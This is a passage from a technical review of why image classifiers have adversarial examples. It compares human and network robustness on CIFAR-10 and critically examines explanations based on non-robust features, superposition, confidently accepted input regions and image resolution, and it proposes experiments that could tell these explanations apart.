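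Testing people on random noise cannot fill this gap. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's labels are stable under random changes up to an ℓ2 length of 30. The bound of Ford and colleagues applies to human classifiers too. It implies that the typical noisy copy can be at an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.5 from the nearest mislabeled image only if the error rate at that noise level is below about one in 20 billion. If someone labeled 1,000 noisy copies of a picture without a mistake, that would rule out only error rates above about 0.3 percent.

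### Attacked images that change class

Some attacked images fool people because the attack has changed what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals.

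Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set was 90.46 percent, which implies that they got about 64 percent of the 2,629 right. Their accuracy on these images was 25 percent lower than on the unaltered versions. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, so roughly a third of the shortfall from 100 percent would remain without an attack.

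Bartoldson and colleagues classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They classed the other 727 images, about 7 percent of the test set, as invalid. In 39 percent of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Many of these pictures clearly showed another class, and the rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

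They conclude that the ℓ∞ budget is a flawed test because it allows changes after which the original label no longer fits. As further support, they point out that the human figure of about 90 percent matches the ceiling their scaling law predicts for networks. But that figure comes from three team members looking at 32×32 pictures, and the paper notes that they were not themselves under attack. The 90.46 percent is therefore at best an upper limit on human robustness.

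Invalid images also affect how we count a network's errors. If an attacked picture of a horse now shows a deer and the network answers "deer", the leaderboard counts an error, but the answer is correct under the error region definition. If the network classified all 727 invalid images correctly before the attack, leaving them out of the error count would reduce the share of its correctly classified images with a known adversarial error from 21.3 to 13.6 percent.

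*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases with the same limit on perturbation size. Most people who saw one attacked picture of a house called it a road, as the network did, and they consistently mistook an attacked picture of the sea for a mountain. An even smaller change can alter what people see in a simple picture. In an example from *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018), changing a single pixel turns a 6 into a 5.

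### When a person counts as wrong

Whether these cases count as mistakes depends on who decides the true label. If the true label is whatever most people say about the altered picture, then people as a group are never wrong, so by definition they have no adversarial examples, however large the allowed change. Elsayed and colleagues make this point and therefore do not define a mistake as a departure from human judgment.

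A classifier that is perfect by definition would not refute the data claim either, because under the error region definition the claim covers only imperfect classifiers. Human vision is a counterexample only if it makes some errors and few of them are close to ordinary images.

One solution is to compare each person's answer with the majority answer of other people who have plenty of time. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, which used pictures chosen to be difficult for networks, a person's choice matched the majority of the other nine viewers about 86 percent of the time. Individuals therefore make errors by this standard, but they agree often enough to make it meaningful. If the data claim is true, nearly every photograph has a version within the budget that a given person would mislabel and most others would not. Nobody has searched for such versions by fitting a model to one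 person's answers, as Guo and colleagues did with neurons.

Another solution is to label each image by the object that was in front of the camera. This fixes the label of the original photograph without asking anyone, but Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered image is no longer a photograph of a real scene. Keeping the original label amounts to using the corrupted instance definition. By that standard, people make mistakes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including on some pictures that now plainly show something else. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people still gave the original label for about 90 percent of the attacked images, so the data claim fails at this budget unless attacks designed for people would succeed far more often.

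## Experiments that separate the possible causes

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 fails on every CIFAR-10 test image under attack at 8/255, while the leading adversarially trained network still classifies most of them correctly. The distribution of images therefore can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, and much of the ordinary network's fragility must come from what it learned. Researchers have proposed that the network relies on faint patterns that do predict the label, that it stores too many features in too few dimensions, or that it confidently accepts far too many inputs. They have tested these ideas by changing the training images, the network and the size of the images.

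### Fragile patterns that predict the label

A feature here is any measurable property of an image that helps predict its label. It is non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse what it indicates.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one number in each input, also +1 or −1, matches it 90 percent of the time. Each of 3,000 other numbers has a mean of 0.05 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average of those 3,000 has the same sign as the label 99.7 percent of the time, so training for accuracy favours using it. But an attacker who shifts every number by 0.1 away from the label changes that mean to −0.05 times the label, and accuracy falls to 0.3 percent. A classifier that uses only the first number stays 90 percent accurate under this attack, because a shift of 0.1 cannot change that number's sign. The explanation is therefore compatible with the evidence against the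 data claim, since a robust classifier exists even though the fragile pattern is in the data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real images contain such patterns. They slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images to make an ordinary network misclassify them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested that network on unaltered images with their true labels.

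In one version, the new label follows from the old one by a fixed rule, so every dog image is labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The network trained on these images instead performed well on the ordinary test set, so it must have learned something useful from alterations that people can hardly see.

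Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mainly contained the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on it produced a network with some robustness on the standard test set, so ordinary training does not always lead to fragility. However, building the set required a robust network, and the images may contain information that network learned from adversarial training.

The relabelling experiment shows that a classifier can learn from fragile patterns alone, but not that most adversarial examples depend on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some do not, and describes these "adversarial bugs" as blind spots of one particular set of weights. This objection fits the experiment in which Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images, where most of the changes that fooled one network did not fool the other.

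Another objection is that the alterations carry information about the trained network they were computed from, as well as about the photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that each alteration encodes a mixture of useful features that overlap inside that network. If so, the new network learns from the mixture, and the result does not require a separate class of fragile patterns in the images.

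### Too many features in too few dimensions

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with others, and activating one feature partly activates or suppresses those it overlaps with. This interference does little harm on ordinary images if only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that ordinary images never contain.

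In a small example, an input lists the evidence for four classes, and the right answer is the class with the most. The network keeps only two numbers, the evidence for class 1 minus that for class 3, and the evidence for class 2 minus that for class 4. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), class 1 scores 0.6, class 2 scores 0.5, and the network correctly answers class 1. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.15, the score of class 1 falls to 0.45 and the network answers class 2, even though class 1 still has the most evidence and the evidence for class 2 hasn't changed. A network that kept all four numbers could compare them directly and would never be wrong.

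Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained linear networks on a larger version of this task. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true answer. Attacks worked when the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than classes. They worked more often as classes were added and the hidden layer's size stayed fixed. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any budget they tried.

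That last experiment shows that compression can cause vulnerability, but it doesn't separate interference from other sources of error, because removing superposition also removed all the network's errors. With enough dimensions, the network computes the right answer for every input, and a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error region definition.

The structure of the attacks is more specific to this explanation. In a linear network, the best ℓ2 attack changes each input value in proportion to the overlap between its stored direction and the difference between the two classes' directions. The changes PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. However, close agreement was to be expected, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is exactly the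 predicted direction.

Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When Stevinson and colleagues made the inputs uncorrelated, networks with different random initializations arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred between them. Correlations between pairs of classes raised the figure to 33 percent. When a pattern of correlations linked all the classes, it led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. Shared data could therefore make separately trained networks vulnerable to the same attacks, as in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, but here it would do so by shaping how each network arranges its features.

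They then trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how it changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the actual and predicted changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100.

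With two dimensions, part of that correlation is unavoidable, because all ten scores are combinations of the same two numbers. Accuracy on unaltered images was also only 58.7 percent, against 89.3 percent with ten dimensions. The low correlation at ten dimensions is more informative. It is an average over successful attacks, so attacks at 2/255 still fooled that network even though interference between class directions explained little of their pattern. Earlier layers may also have had interference, which this measurement doesn't cover.

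Stronger weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, can produce the same effect without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it in transformers that had no such layer, the number of directions needed to explain 95 percent of the variation in the network's final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe which changes an attack makes, not how small a change is enough for the attack to succeed.

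Gorton and Lewis tested both whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and whether adversarial training affects superposition. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. It stores more features in superposition when each one appears less often in the training inputs. Across 30 such networks, a perturbation a tenth as long as a typical input damaged the reconstruction more as superposition increased, except for a dip where features settle into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition when feature frequency was held fixed. In the networks they compared most closely, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

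For real photographs, they could change only robustness, since nobody has a method for setting the amount of superposition in a full network. They took versions of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against perturbations of different sizes. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features in a long learned list. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activity that varied in fewer directions might also be easier to reconstruct.

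Attacked images also activated more of these learned features. In the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the single-step attack.

Superposition cannot be the only cause, because the linear digit classifiers of 2013 had adversarial examples too. A linear classifier for MNIST needs only ten class directions in 784 dimensions, so nothing forces them to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause, in which case a robust network would always have to give up some capacity. Larger networks do gain more from adversarial training, but the law of Bubeck and Sellke also predicts that robustness needs more parameters, so this does not favour either explanation.

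### The inputs a network accepts with confidence

Salvatore and colleagues study all the inputs that a network would confidently assign to a class, including ones that don't look like anything recognizable. For class c, this "perceptual manifold", as they call it, is the set of images in the cube [0,1]ᴰ that the network assigns to class c with probability above 0.9. They argue that if the manifold for "cat" spreads through nearly all of image space, then every image of a dog or truck must lie close to it.

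They sample the region as follows.

1. Start from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Follow the gradient that raises the log-probability of class c.
3. Return any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to its nearest limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep that image.

After up to a million such walks, they measure the spread of the images with the participation ratio,

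(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λ's are the variances along the principal axes. If the samples vary equally along three axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is 3.

The ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, compared with about 10 for real CIFAR-10 images of one class. Across 18 networks from the leaderboard, those with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower ratios, and the most robust have ratios of about 250. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP's ratio is just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

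The participation ratio measures how evenly the sampled images spread out, and is not a dimension in the usual sense. A network's probabilities vary continuously with the input, so around any image with a probability above 0.9 there is a small ball of images that also have a probability above 0.9. Every non-empty accepted region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or ordinary.

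That spread depends heavily on the starting noise. A million noise images that had taken no steps would have a ratio of about 3,063, because 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063. The walks for ordinary networks are very short, so their endpoints are still almost pure noise and should have a ratio near the 3,060 observed. The result does show that the region comes close to almost every noise image. Salvatore and colleagues also present the distance from noise to the region as a second test of their hypothesis, but the two measurements are not independent, since short walks leave the ratio high.

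For the truck class, they repeated the walks starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter but correlated with those from noise, which supports using noise to compare distances. Testing whether the starting point biases the ratio would also require comparing the ratios.

The fixed threshold is another source of bias. Robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7 on CIFAR-10 images they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give it 0.95 or more. With a threshold of 0.9, a robust network's accepted region for a class leaves out typical photographs of that class, and a walk has to go further to reach it. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.65 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, doubling all its scores raises 0.65 to 0.97. This enlarges the accepted region without changing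 any label or adversarial example. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold to each network's usual confidence.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because people accept more than clean photographs. They still recognize a cat under faint grain. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every image in a class spreads the set in all 3,072 directions but raises a ratio of 10 only to about 11. The ratio for real images is therefore a poor guide to how large a region people would accept.

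To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the accepted region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions. Its average squared distance from a random point in the cube is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the longest ℓ2 change that a budget of 8/255 permits. Size matters as well as dimension. By the same formula, a random point lies about 21.6 from a filled ball of radius 1, which has all 3,072 dimensions.

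The evidence thus consists of a toy model and a correlation across 18 networks. Salvatore and colleagues go further and conclude that a network cannot be robust unless the dimensions of machine and human regions match. A simple construction contradicts this general claim. Any robust classifier can be modified to answer "cat" with full confidence for every input more than 3 away, in ℓ2 distance, from all natural images. This change creates no adversarial examples within a distance of 3 of any photograph. But every walk towards "cat" from random noise then stops at once, and the participation ratio for "cat" is 3,063.

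One of their own networks also shows that substantial robustness can coexist with a very high ratio. Its robust accuracy is 43.21 percent, and its class ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In the most robust networks, however, some walks that began in noise ended in recognizable horses, dogs and deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest ratios. Adversarial training evidently changes how a network responds far from any photograph, but it is still unknown whether this change causes the robustness or only accompanies it.

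### The same pictures at different sizes

Varying image size tests whether the number of dimensions itself causes fragility. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the photographs in VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels. They combined each of four network designs with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or noise removal from the input. This gave 192 networks (4 designs × 4 methods × 4 sizes × 3 datasets), each trained and tested at one size.

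Their attack takes small gradient steps until the label changes. For each network, they report the mean squared change per pixel value that is enough to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had labelled correctly. This number falls as the images grow, so they conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make.

Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of values and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 length. For CLIP with a small added classifier on VegSeed, the length is √(12,288 × 1.74 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.15 at 64×64 and √(480,000 × 1.73 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.29 at 400×400. It nearly doubles even though the change per value shrinks. The "most robust" rows below use the best of the 16 networks at each size.

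| Dataset and network | Mean squared change, 64×64 | Mean squared change, 400×400 | Fall | ℓ2 length, 64×64 | ℓ2 length, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP, ordinary training | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 10-fold | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| VegSeed, most robust | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, most robust | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 22-fold | 0.93 | 1.25 |
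| ResynthDB, MobileNet, ordinary training | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 92-fold | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The falls can be compared with two predictions. The theorems about random weights predict errors at an ℓ2 distance that stays about the same as images grow, and so does the cube theorem if the density of a class stays bounded. The mean squared change would then fall 39-fold, because a 400×400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one. If networks instead tolerated the same change relative to the image's ℓ2 length, the mean squared change would not fall at all. The first four rows lie between these predictions, so larger images are harder to attack when measured by ℓ2 distance but easier when measured by relative change. For the two ordinary networks on ResynthDB, larger images are easier to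 attack by both measures.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be strongest for ResynthDB because telling image generators apart relies on weaker cues. If those cues are fine traces that appear only at high resolution, this result fits an explanation based on non-robust features better than one based on dimension alone.

The CLIP row needs further caution because CLIP resizes every picture to 224×224 pixels. The network always receives 150,528 values, and only the detail in the picture varies. The perturbations are also tiny, with a root-mean-square change of about a third of a grey step at 64×64 and a tenth at 400×400. Saving the altered picture in an ordinary image file would round away every change of less than half a step.

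They also attacked the most robust networks toward a chosen wrong label. Averaged over the possible targets, the mean squared change was 2.2 to 3.9 times as large as when any wrong label would do, so the perturbation was about 1.5 to 2 times as long. Most classes therefore have regions nearly as close to an image as that of the nearest wrong class, much as Salvatore and colleagues suppose.

Shrinking large photographs changes both the number of pixels and the amount of detail. Shafahi and colleagues had already separated the two by copying pixels to enlarge MNIST digits. By their theorem, copying pixels doesn't change the limit that the data place on robustness, measured relative to image size, so any extra fragility in the enlarged digits must come from the networks.

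Networks with ordinary training were far more fragile on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, the pattern matched the theorem. The range of ℓ2 budgets over which the network went from robust to vulnerable was twice as wide at 56×56 pixels as at 28×28, and doubled again at 112×112. So the extra fragility came from ordinary training.

Shafahi and colleagues suspect that their adversarially trained networks are close to the limit set by the data, but the doubling doesn't establish this. A classifier that averages each block and then applies a fragile 28×28 network would show the same doubling, however far it was from the limit.

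Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56×56 images of digits with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and nearly the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which they expect to spread each class more evenly through the cube of possible images. CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn, so its networks may have been further from the best possible ones.

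### Experiments that would divide the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true of the same network. Photographs may contain fragile patterns that predict the label, a network may store those patterns so that they interfere with one another, and the regions it assigns to each class may then pass close to almost every image. The explanations conflict only when someone presents one as the main cause.

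Training on the robust images of Ilyas and colleagues could help show whether fragile patterns or interference is the main cause. One could train some networks on those images and others on ordinary ones, giving some networks in each group a narrow layer like that of Stevinson and colleagues and the rest a wide one. If fragile patterns are the main cause, training on the robust images should produce robustness with either layer. If interference is the main cause, the narrow layer should destroy most of that robustness, and the wide one should increase robustness even in networks trained on ordinary images. A full test would also have to control interference in the earlier layers, which nobody yet knows how to do.

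A simpler experiment could test the claim about accepted regions by adding random noise images to the training set and teaching the network to give every class a low probability on them. Walks from noise would then have to go much further, and the participation ratio might fall sharply. If PGD still found errors next to nearly every photograph, a large accepted region would be a side effect of fragility, not its cause.

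To test the effect of image size, researchers could repeat the enlarged-digit experiment with photographs. They would enlarge 64×64 pictures to 448×448 by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block, train the same network designs on these and on real 448×448 versions of the same pictures, and attack both sets of networks. The enlarged pictures contain no new detail, so if the change per pixel value needed to fool the networks fell on them, the fall would come from the networks. Any further fall on the real versions would come from the added detail or from how the networks use it.
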